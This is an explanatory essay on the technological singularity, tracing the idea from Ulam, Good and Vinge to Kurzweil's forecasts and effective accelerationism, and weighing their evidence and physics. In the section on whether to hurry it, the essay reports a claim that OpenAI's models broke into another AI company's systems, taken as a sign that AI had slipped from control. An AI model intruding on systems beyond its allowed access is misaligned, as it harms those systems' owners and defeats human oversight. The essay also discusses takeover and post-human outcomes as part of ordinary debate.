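# Whether a technological singularity is approaching, and what accelerationists expect of it

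## What people mean by the singularity

The technological singularity is a supposed period in which artificial intelligence (AI) drives technological change faster than people can predict or follow. Forecasts of its date have ranged from before 2000 to the middle of the twenty-first century, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies said it had already begun. Accelerationists expect transformative technology soon and want people to build it faster. Sceptics expect AI to change the world at roughly the pace of earlier technologies. The two sides disagree about the evidence and often about what the word means, as writers have used it in at least three senses since the 1950s.

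### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without limit. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) wrote a memoir of his friend, a Hungarian-American mathematician who did early work on the theory of computing. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam gave the subject one sentence and did not mention intelligent machines. Later writers attribute the phrase to von Neumann, but it may be Ulam's own, because he put von Neumann's words in quotation marks just before this sentence but used none for the sentence itself.

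In 1951 the British computing pioneer Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes alongside Turing during the war, proposed a mechanism, which he set out most fully in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965). The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than any person could, and those machines could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided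 that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his definition guarantees only that the machine designs better than people do. Unless the machines' ability grows faster than the remaining problems get harder, each round of improvement could be smaller than the last, and the process could gradually stop.

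The documentary filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that Good never used the word "singularity", although press accounts such as Shivam's *AI singularity explained* (2026) present Good's argument as a description of it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the word to the idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* reproduces his recollection that he first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and a January 1983 article in which he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole. At the time he was worried partly as a novelist, and complained that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

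Ten years later, Vinge (1993) made the full case in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He described the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality ...". Minds of greater than human intelligence would cause it, and he saw four ways to get them: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users could do so together, people could link themselves closely to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. He expected a sharp break because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such experiments even faster would leave people as far behind as people have left the animals. He said he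 would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he wrote, fast progress would bring only a "glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He also wrote that if the singularity did not happen, computer hardware would stop improving because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design, and the world would enter a golden age that was also an end of progress. His list of his own writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk on this possibility, "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

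Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005, Kurzweil Library copy), defines the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Unlike Vinge, Kurzweil derived the singularity from long-run trends in technology, which he took to be exponential, and expected people to merge with their machines instead of being left behind by them. He did not predict singular growth in the strict mathematical sense, which exceeds every finite level before some finite date. He wrote that growth rates would stay finite and would only look vertical to people who had not enhanced themselves. He expected the singularity in about 2045, according to AI Impacts' summary *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*.

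By 2026 the word was being used even more loosely. The magazine article *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) defines it as a turning point after which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up with, and does not require the AI to be smarter than people. Kahn also reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told their investors in a letter that the world had entered the singularity on January 1, but conceded in the same letter that the term is "fuzzy and perhaps overworked".

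### Three claims that share the name

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, tried to clear up the confusion in a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He overlooked Ulam when he credited Vinge with coining the word, but his division of the subject into three schools of thought is still the most useful one. Each school has a core claim and a bolder strong claim.

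Kurzweil's school, accelerating change, argues that because technology helps people make more technology, change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to the future. The strong version holds that progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

Vinge's school, the event horizon, is named after the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing returns. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything in history. The strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you can't predict what a smarter mind will do without being as smart yourself. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, for example, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue. But the strong claim goes too far, since a spectator who can't name Deep Blue's next move can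 still bet sensibly on who will win.

The intelligence explosion school includes Good and Yudkowsky himself. It holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong form of this view, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it.

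Yudkowsky noticed that the core claims support one another but the strong claims contradict one another. Suppose someone uses Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to forecast the computers of 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecast contradicts the event horizon claim, which rules out predictions past that point. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion claim, because machines that design chips at machine speed would not keep to the pace set by human engineers.

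Even the modest claims can come true separately. Computer hardware, for example, accelerated without a horizon or an explosion. Vinge remarked in 1993 on how steady its curve had been for decades, and in that time people directed chip design and could forecast the next chips fairly well.

A horizon could occur on its own. Suppose that doctors, following Vinge's biological route, found a treatment that raised human intelligence well above its natural limit, but the gain could not be repeated. The people who received it might remake politics or religion in ways that nobody else could have foreseen. But their greater intelligence would not lead to further increases, and the yearly number of new inventions might hardly change.

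An intelligence explosion on its own is harder to picture but possible. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a case in which AI improves its own software so effectively that AI progress accelerates without better chips or more chip factories. Such an explosion could follow decades of technological stagnation. If laboratories and factories could not use the new ideas any faster than the old ones, technology as a whole would not speed up afterwards. And if the system were docile in Good's sense and explained its plans when asked, people could still foresee what would happen.

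So evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another. Rapid growth in computing power supports the claim of accelerating change, but it does not show whether AI can take over its own development. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made this objection to the announcements of 2026, saying that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity" (quoted in Shivam).

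### AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Three further terms appear in nearly every argument about the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work. Definitions vary widely, so a forecast of AGI means little until the forecaster says what would count. Kurzweil's best-known milestone, for instance, is a machine passing a Turing test, which he predicts will happen by 2029. In that test, a judge holds a written conversation and tries to tell the machine from a person, which is a much narrower requirement than doing most people's jobs. Most writers treat AGI as a stage on the way to the singularity, but AGI could also arrive without leading to one if the systems were very expensive to run or did AI research no better than human researchers.

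Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and Good's ultraintelligent machine is an early version of the idea. Vinge distinguished a weak kind, which is like a human mind but faster, from a strong kind, which would also differ in quality. At Vinge's figure of a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. He doubted that speed alone could produce the strong kind, since a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog time might never arrive at a human insight. Vinge's singularity requires superintelligence of some kind, whereas accelerating change does not.

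Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI systems do part or all of the work of building better AI systems, which then do that work better. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes RSI as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and the singularity as the supposed end state. This sequence fits Good's school best. People could also build a superintelligence through ordinary engineering, and an AI that was brilliant at AI research but mediocre at everything else could start RSI before anyone had built AGI.

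RSI comes in degrees in practice, though Shivam calls it a threshold that people can in principle check, since a system either does it or does not. Zhang and colleagues adopt a scale from Yampolskiy on which weak RSI improves a system's performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, while strong RSI improves the system's capacity to improve. They judge that nearly all current language models and agents are at the weak level and that no system in use has convincingly reached the strong one. The programs in their survey typically rewrite their own instructions, stored skills or code, and tend to stop improving after a few rounds. Those results are less informative about an AI company whose staff and models share the research. Anthropic reports that its Claude models write over 80 percent of the code the company adopts. Such a company already has RSI under the broad definition,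 though it may be a long way from meeting the strict one.

### Whether it is coming, and whether to hurry it

Predicting rapid change does not settle whether anyone should speed it up. Good's career illustrates this. His paper opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1998, aged 82, he wrote in a biographical note for an award that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". Barrat, who received a copy of the note from Good's former assistant, found that Good still expected the machines but now thought rivalry between nations would keep people from stopping a takeover. Someone who accepts the forecast still has to decide whether people can control such machines, whether slowing down is feasible, and what people would lose by delaying.

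Vinge thought that much of this choice was an illusion. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that banned it would just let someone else develop it first. In his view, people could influence little beyond the starting conditions.

Accelerationists expect the singularity and want it sooner, as Good did when he asked for "early construction". The most outspoken of them today belong to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and calls for unrestricted technological growth, above all in AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that he had waited for the singularity all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive", according to Kahn. Such enthusiasm alone does not make someone an accelerationist, because a person can share it and still want to go carefully.

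Shivam reports that Barrat agreed with Altman that the singularity had begun, but drew the opposite lesson. His evidence was that OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, which to him meant that AI had "slipped from our control". He expects the change and wants it to happen more slowly. That month, more than 1,100 researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing the development of the most advanced AI. Many of them share Barrat's view in part, but they wanted these measures ready in case automated research began to outpace the institutions that oversee it, and did not ask for a slowdown yet.

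People who doubt the singularity also disagree with each other about AI policy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), a profile of Nick Bostrom, reported that many prominent AI researchers found his warnings about superintelligence implausible, or thought they distracted from the technology's near-term benefits and moral dilemmas. Oren Etzioni, who then led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, dismissed the fear of machine intelligence as a "Frankenstein complex". Doubters who care mainly about the benefits will favour building more AI and see no need for rules against a superintelligence they don't expect. Those more concerned with the moral dilemmas may want strict rules now for existing systems, to protect people who lose work or are treated unfairly because of them. The profile added that the AI of 2015 could barely guide a robot to open a door, which is no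 longer a good reason for doubt.

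## The argument from long-run exponential trends

Kurzweil bases his forecast on the law of accelerating returns, his claim that technology improves at an increasing rate. He set it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), four years before *The Singularity Is Near*. He has defended it ever since and kept the same forecast dates, although some of the numbers behind them have changed.

### How the law works

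The law starts from a feedback loop in which people use the best tools of one period to make the tools of the next, and better tools speed up that work. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical book chapter on Kurzweil, gives the example of pottery furnaces, which led to smelting and eventually to bronze and steel tools. Engineers now design computer chips on computers. Kurzweil adds a second loop, in which people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, and this raises the growth rate. He calls the result double exponential growth, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the last. In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time.

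Any single method of improving a technology eventually reaches a limit, as transistors can't shrink below the size of atoms. Kurzweil accepts that each method follows an S-curve, which starts slowly, climbs steeply and then flattens. But he argues that a new method takes over when the old one flattens, so the technology as a whole keeps improving exponentially. He calls this handover a paradigm shift. He also extends his law of accelerating returns back through biological evolution, in which the first cells took billions of years to develop and humanoids only millions.

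He believes people overlook all this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. In 2001 he estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. The arithmetic is roughly right (a doubling every ten years gives about 15,000), but progress has no agreed unit. Computing is easier to measure, so most of the argument relies on it.

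### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil's main evidence is the price-performance of computing, or how many calculations per second a dollar buys after inflation. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, plots this for the best machines from 1939 to 2023 on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points lie roughly along one. His *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* puts the total increase at 75 quadrillion-fold, from 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar to half a trillion.

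According to the 2024 book, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had 18 years earlier, in 2005, and price-performance was doubling about every sixteen months. The two figures are consistent, since an 11,200-fold increase is about 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months over 18 years.

If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every 16 months, it will grow by a factor of about 181 in ten years and 32,768 in twenty. A computing job that costs $1,000 today would then cost about $5.50 in ten years and three cents in twenty.

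### From the curve to 2029 and 2045

To derive dates from this curve, Kurzweil estimates how much computing a brain does. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, puts simulating the brain's functions at ten thousand trillion calculations per second and forecasts that $1,000 will buy this much computing power around 2023. He considers such hardware necessary but not sufficient, because someone also has to work out the software. Since 1999, he has given 2029 as the date when a computer will pass the Turing test. In Science Friday's *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he also described the 2029 milestone as AGI, meaning a computer that can do anything a human can.

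He expects the merger to begin in the 2030s, when people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in higher thought, to computers in the cloud. Robots the size of blood cells would enter the brain through its capillaries and provide the link. By 2045 this would expand human intelligence millions of times over, an event he calls the singularity. AI Impacts infers that he reached this date largely by extrapolating from hardware, and partly by guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

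Kurzweil considered a still steeper kind of growth and rejected it. If each doubling of the world's knowledge made it grow four times as fast, knowledge would become infinite on a definite date, which is singular growth in the strict sense. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. He also thought the data up to 2005 fitted a double exponential, which keeps getting steeper but stays finite at every date.

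### His forecasts so far

In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 percent, while some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Such scores can differ partly because many of his predictions leave room for judgement. In 1999, for example, he predicted that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009, and the scorer has to decide what counts as commonplace. A percentage also weights safe and bold predictions equally.

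Kurzweil has had clear successes. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat a human at chess by 2000, and one did in 1997. But in 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to restore him to a biological age of forty. Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, complains that many of Kurzweil's predictions missed their dates and that the new book does not explain why.

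Kurzweil's numerical forecasts need less interpretation. In 2005 he expected $1,000 to buy ten thousand trillion calculations per second by about 2023. By the figure he gave Science Friday, it bought 135 trillion, about 1/75 of the forecast. His more generous figure of half a trillion per dollar gives 500 trillion, which is still only 1/20. *Halfway to the Singularity*, an online essay that uses Kurzweil's own data, also puts the gap at two orders of magnitude. At sixteen months per doubling, the hardware is six to eight years behind his forecast.

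Ray Kurzweil's forecast is late because the doublings in computing per dollar stopped getting faster. In 2001 he reported that computing per dollar had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by the end. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gives a formula that continues this pattern and implies growth of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023, but he later reported growth of 11,200-fold. In 2024 he told Science Friday that the trend was "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means ordinary exponential growth, without the rising growth rate that was central to his law.

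This is a bigger problem for 2045 than for 2029. If computing per dollar keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁹ calculations per second in 2045, which *Halfway to the Singularity* treats as the most anyone should expect. The 2005 formula gives about 2 × 10²⁴ for that year, a level computers would not reach until the late 2060s at the slower rate. Kurzweil kept the date but lowered the scale of the change, from machine intelligence billions of times more powerful than biological intelligence to an expansion of people's minds by a factor of millions. Because he kept the date after its main input changed so much, the date can't depend very closely on that input.

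The 2029 forecast has held up much better. Kurzweil recalls that experts at a Stanford conference about his prediction typically expected human-level AI to take a century. By May 2022, he writes, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved even earlier for a time. He deserves credit for holding a view that most experts rejected. Still, AI got this far without computing becoming as cheap as he predicted, so his success is only weak evidence for the curve. His second loop may partly explain the progress, because companies have spent heavily on computers for AI instead of waiting for prices to fall.

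### Milestones and S-curves

Kurzweil also supports the law with lists of great events, from the first cells to the internet, which seem to come at ever shorter intervals. But the choice of milestones could produce this pattern by itself, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones and are more likely to call them milestones. *Machines of Loving Grace* adds that Kurzweil's chart actually shows a countdown to the present on a logarithmic scale. A historian in 1900 who chose events the same way could have drawn a similar chart that converged on 1900.

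Kurzweil points out that he found the same trend in milestones from fifteen different sources, which makes it unlikely that he picked only the events that suited him. But the people who made those lists were all looking back from roughly the same moment, so they may share a bias towards the recent past.

One of his series shows how much the apparent trend depends on where the list ends. The step from the horse-drawn cart to the car took five thousand years, and the step from the car to the Moon landing of 1969 took less than a century. If the intervals had kept shrinking in that proportion, the next comparable advance in transport would have come by about 1971, but no such advance happened.

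The computing data don't have this problem, but they are open to the objection that exponential growth often turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Rabbits in a new habitat multiply exponentially until they run short of food and space. Before the curve bends, no one can tell from the numbers alone whether it will. Kurzweil replies that evolution and technology draw on resources that are nearly unlimited for now, since each stage supplies better tools and human ingenuity keeps producing new options. He thinks the physical limits of computation are more than a century away.

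The history of computing gives Kurzweil some support. He counts five kinds of machine, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits, so growth has continued through four changes of technology. People who expected it to stop soon have also been wrong. Crooked Timber's *Singularity review repost* (2012) discusses an estimate that chip-makers had about three generations of progress left, enough for perhaps a hundredfold gain. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling every sixteen months, computing per dollar grew about 300-fold between 2012 and 2023. The review also cites Gordon Moore's remark that the industry had never planned more than two or three generations ahead, so a short list of planned improvements was little evidence that progress was about to end.

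The curve is less smooth than a law would suggest. Kurzweil traces it back to at least the 1880s, but *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus, 2002) found only a small improvement, perhaps tenfold, in the century before the Second World War, followed by a sharp acceleration. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, citing Nordhaus's work, reports that performance grew by less than 30 percent a year in the 1960s and 1970s and by about 80 percent a year after 1980.

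More recent estimates are mostly slower than Kurzweil's. On one measure in AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, computing per dollar doubled every 3.7 years up to early 2017. The blog post *Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* (2023) cites studies that found a doubling time of two to three years. Small differences in this number lead to very different futures:

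| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, rate in 2001 | 1 year | 1,024-fold | about 1,050,000-fold |
| Kurzweil, rate in 2024 | 16 months | 181-fold | 32,768-fold |
| Middle of the studies' range | 2.5 years | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| AI Impacts | 3.7 years | 6.5-fold | 42-fold |

*Super-exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* nevertheless defends the steeper curve. It argues that the recent studies cover too short a period and so capture only graphics chips, a single paradigm with its own S-curve. The post says the double exponential has held since 1900 and could make computing roughly a thousand times cheaper by 2030, compared with ten times cheaper on the ordinary trend. But the best chip in its own table performs about 129 trillion calculations per second for $1,000, and only at low precision, where a chip does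 more calculations by keeping fewer digits. Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was nearly 80 times higher, a gap that is easy to miss on a chart covering so many powers of ten.

Kurzweil's reply to the S-curve objection now depends on a fifth handover from one computing technology to the next. In 2001 he expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take its place. In the 2024 book he still describes the transistor's successors as future technologies. Someone may yet build them, and cheaper manufacturing could lower the price of computing even if chips stop getting faster. But by his own dates the last handover, to integrated circuits, began around 1958, and four handovers are limited evidence that another will always arrive on time.

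### Cheaper computing and useful results

Even a perfect forecast of computing prices would not establish what people could do with the computers. In a 2005 reader comment on Econlib, Barkley Rosser pointed out that doubling the rate of innovation need not double the rate of productivity growth, because research can bring diminishing returns. He wrote that the number of patents had been accelerating for decades, while productivity growth had changed only slightly from one decade to the next.

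A comment on *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* makes a related point with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a job can save no more than the time that part takes. If calculation takes half of a research project and laboratory work the other half, even an infinitely fast computer only halves the total time.

Kurzweil sometimes writes as if this gap did not exist. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, he predicts 175 years of progress at today's rate within the next ten years. His 2001 estimate, that the rate of progress doubles every decade, would give about 14 years. The figure of 175 is close to the 181-fold growth in computing per dollar over ten years, so he may be counting cheaper computing as progress.

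Kurzweil's best example of cheaper computing producing something useful is the neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one, told Kurzweil in 1964 that adding more layers would overcome its main weaknesses, but he died in 1971 without testing the idea. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and data than were available until the mid-2010s. They then solved problems that no earlier program could handle, and they underlie today's AI. By Kurzweil's count, computing per dollar grew 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. For most of that time the extra power did little for neural networks, and nobody could have predicted from the price trend alone when it would start to matter.

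## Effective accelerationism and its argument from physics and markets

Kurzweil expects technology to speed up because people use each generation of tools to make the next. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) trace the same acceleration to the physics of energy and conclude that people should help it along.

The movement started among engineers at large technology companies. During the Covid pandemic, several of them met under pseudonyms for late-night voice discussions on Twitter, and in May 2022 one who called himself Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism" there, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good and includes many people who want AI developed more slowly. In December 2023, Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left a machine-learning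 job at one of these companies and started his own company. Verdon recalled that talented engineers felt crushed by bureaucracy and kept hearing that they were bad people, so he wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

### The founders' argument

The founders set out their reasoning in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that relies on ideas from thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the chemical energy in food. Entropy roughly measures how far energy and matter have spread out into disorder. Dissipation turns free energy into waste heat, which raises entropy.

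The founders start from the claim that matter with energy flowing through it rearranges itself to capture more of that energy, a process the physicist Jeremy England called dissipative adaptation. They take his work to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Living things do this, and do more of it by reproducing, so the founders regard evolution as a special case of the process. Intelligence continues it on a shorter timescale, because an animal that recognises patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. They suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

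The founders call companies and states "meta-organisms", each made of many people. Under capitalism, they compete for resources, which tend to flow to the ones that are useful to civilization as a whole. The founders therefore consider capitalism a form of intelligence that searches for useful arrangements much as evolution does.

The founders argue that a search like this needs variety, and they cite a theorem by the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher that links the speed of evolution to the amount of variation in fitness. They say governments suppress variety because a simpler society is easier to control. They also say that officials have incomplete information and models too crude for a chaotic system, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy damages everything below it. So when a new technology appears, the founders want people to discover its uses through the free market.

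They conclude that people should speed this process up, whether or not the resulting intelligence is human. E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it accepts minds that run on chips instead of brain cells. Most free energy lies outside the solar system, and Verdon thinks minds will have to move to non-biological hardware to reach it. The founders add that if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots, humans would never have evolved.

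The founders call the end point the "technocapital singularity", with technocapital meaning technology and capital working as one self-reinforcing system. They define it only as the "asymptotic limit" of the adaptation process. In mathematics, this can mean a ceiling at which a curve levels off, or the date at which singular growth in the strict sense becomes infinite. They probably mean growth, since they describe civilizations that capture energy on "grander and grander scales". But they give no date and no quantity to measure, so nobody could check whether their singularity had happened.

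### What the movement takes from Nick Land

The idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who developed his version of accelerationism in the 1990s. The founders credit him in a footnote, but Land went much further than they do. Science and Culture Today's *“Accelerating” Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026) summarises an essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, in whose account Land thinks capitalism is uniquely suited to driving humanity extinct and creating an artificial superintelligence in its place. Land wanted to attack human narcissism, the belief that reality revolves around us. Lê writes that Land's ideas "radically diverge from the reigning conceptions of accelerationism today".

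E/acc keeps Land's picture of a market that drives itself forward, but it doesn't welcome extinction as he does. Its founders instead look forward to a growing civilization that carries consciousness to the stars. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, has said that e/acc supports work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), which he calls "reliability engineering" (The New Atlantis).

Still, effective accelerationism is closer to Land's views than its cheerful tone suggests. If minds on chips count as success, a future without people could count too, provided the machines were conscious. The founders reply that there is no need to worry about unconscious "zombie" intelligences, because conscious ones would outcompete them. They offer no evidence for this beyond their guess that consciousness comes with scale.

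The critic Benjamin Noys coined "accelerationism" more than ten years ago. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a cultural movement that embraces technology to break through to a future after capitalism. Effective accelerationists instead want capitalism to continue and run faster.

### Andreessen's argument from material welfare

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. According to 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*, he argued that regulation had stagnated and demoralized human ingenuity, and that society's only way forward was to develop and adopt new technology faster, above all AI. He listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Citation Needed's *Effective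 obfuscation* points out that he borrowed the term "techno-capital machine" from Land.

Andreessen's case depends on economics rather than thermodynamics. He argues that population and natural resources can't grow forever, so lasting growth has to come from technology. In his account, markets reward people for making things that others will pay for. Competition then lowers prices, which leaves buyers with money for other things and creates demand for further inventions. He calls this an "upward spiral". To show that the public gets most of the benefit, he cites economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value their technology creates. He also argues that delay causes deaths that faster progress could have prevented.

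Andreessen's and Verdon's arguments depend on different evidence. If growth stopped making people better off, Andreessen would lose his main reason for wanting it, but Verdon's argument would be unaffected as long as civilization kept capturing more energy. Many people who use the e/acc label may hold something closer to Andreessen's view, which criticism of the physics doesn't affect.

### Does physics favour intelligence?

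Under the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system almost never falls. The law allows order to increase locally, as in living cells, as long as entropy rises by at least as much elsewhere. But it does not favour such local order or determine how fast any process happens. The e/acc founders therefore need a stronger principle, and they look for it in England's work.

England built on a relation that the physicist Gavin Crooks published in 1999, which compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process running backwards:

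P(forward) / P(backward) = e^ΔS

Here ΔS is the entropy a process releases into its surroundings, in units where Boltzmann's constant equals 1. A process that releases 10 units is about 22,000 times more likely than its reverse. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay that checks e/acc's physics against England's paper, illustrates the relation with billiard balls. Friction slows the balls and warms the table. For the shot to run backwards, the atoms of the cloth would have to return that heat as a push in the right direction, which never happens in practice.

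England then compared two possible outcomes for a system that exchanges heat with its surroundings while an outside source, such as sunlight, drives it. The four terms in his equation cover the internal energy of each outcome, how easily each could revert to the starting point, how much work the system dissipates on the way, and how much that dissipation varies between routes. All else being equal, the outcome with more dissipation is more likely.

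The e/acc founders treat the dissipation term as if it alone determined the outcome, but England warned against this. In a 2015 paper he wrote that the most likely outcome is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet", and that dissipation need not increase over time. For example, a wine glass that absorbs a lot of energy from a loud note may shatter and then absorb much less.

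The other terms matter even in simple cases. The online essay compares the sunlight dissipated by a tree with that dissipated by the bare soil it grows in. Soil turns sunlight into heat immediately, while the tree stores some of the energy and releases it later, so the total hardly differs. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates roughly the same amount of solar energy, yet it has no life. Scientists still have to study a planet's chemistry in detail to find out whether life will appear there, and the equation saves little of that work.

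England's equation does not apply to the universe as a whole, because no known outside source supplies the universe with energy. Even if maximum entropy were the goal, intelligent life would be a poor way to reach it. A black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so throwing matter into a large one produces far more entropy than any living thing could make from it. By the essay's estimate, a civilization that used all the energy of a galaxy would never produce as much entropy as it could prevent by keeping two small black holes from merging.

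Defenders of e/acc can concede that the Earth isn't about to become a black hole and still make the smaller claim that, among the arrangements matter can reach on a sunlit planet, those that harvest energy and copy themselves tend to spread. One commenter on the essay disputes the tree example and thinks the tree dissipates more than the soil. Another suggests looking at a region of air above the ground, where sunlight passes through unless something grows there to catch it. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) defends the broader claim that systems open to energy naturally evolve to increase its flow, and that intelligence is the latest means of doing so.

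The smaller claim is plausible, but it is close to natural selection, which does not generally favour intelligence. Bacteria have thrived for billions of years without brains. Intelligence has helped humans capture a great deal of energy, and AI may help them capture more, but neither follows from a law about dissipation.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour ever larger and smarter civilizations, it would still be unclear why anyone should help it. The founders describe their aim as following the "will of the universe", but a physical tendency isn't usually a reason to further it. A reader of the notes gives the example of a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body's nutrients are due to return to the ecosystem. The doctor may be right about the nutrient cycle, but the woman still has good reason to want treatment.

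It is also unclear why the tendency would need help if it is inevitable. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes an e/acc manifesto as claiming that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped", yet the movement spends much of its effort opposing people who might stop it. If regulators can slow technology down, the tendency leaves people a choice. And since regulators are also products of evolution, an appeal to nature provides no obvious reason to side with the engineers against them.

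Wilhelm Ostwald, who won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1909, drew the opposite duty from physics. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes his "thermodynamic imperative": "Waste not free energy; treasure it and make the best use of it." On this view, burning a library is wrong partly because it destroys order that took a long time to build. Ostwald and Verdon both start from free energy, but Ostwald wants people to be careful with it and Verdon wants them to use more. The e/acc notes leave some doubt about what the energy is for. The early points say that matter converts free energy into entropy, but later ones say that civilizations convert it into "utility". Only utility sounds worth having, and the founders never explain how entropy becomes utility.

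E/acc has two better replies. One is that human values are products of selection. Cultures that value growth displace those that don't, so over time what people think they ought to do will come to match what selection favours. This may be a fair prediction about which values survive, but survival doesn't make values right, since many conquerors have spread theirs by killing people who held others.

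The more persuasive reply appeals to survival, which most people already want, instead of the will of the universe. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* states that systems that stop adapting eventually disappear when their environment changes. Anyone who cares about the survival of intelligent life therefore has a reason to gather resources and, in the long run, to leave the Earth. I find nothing in thermodynamics against this argument, but it makes growth a means of survival rather than an end in itself.

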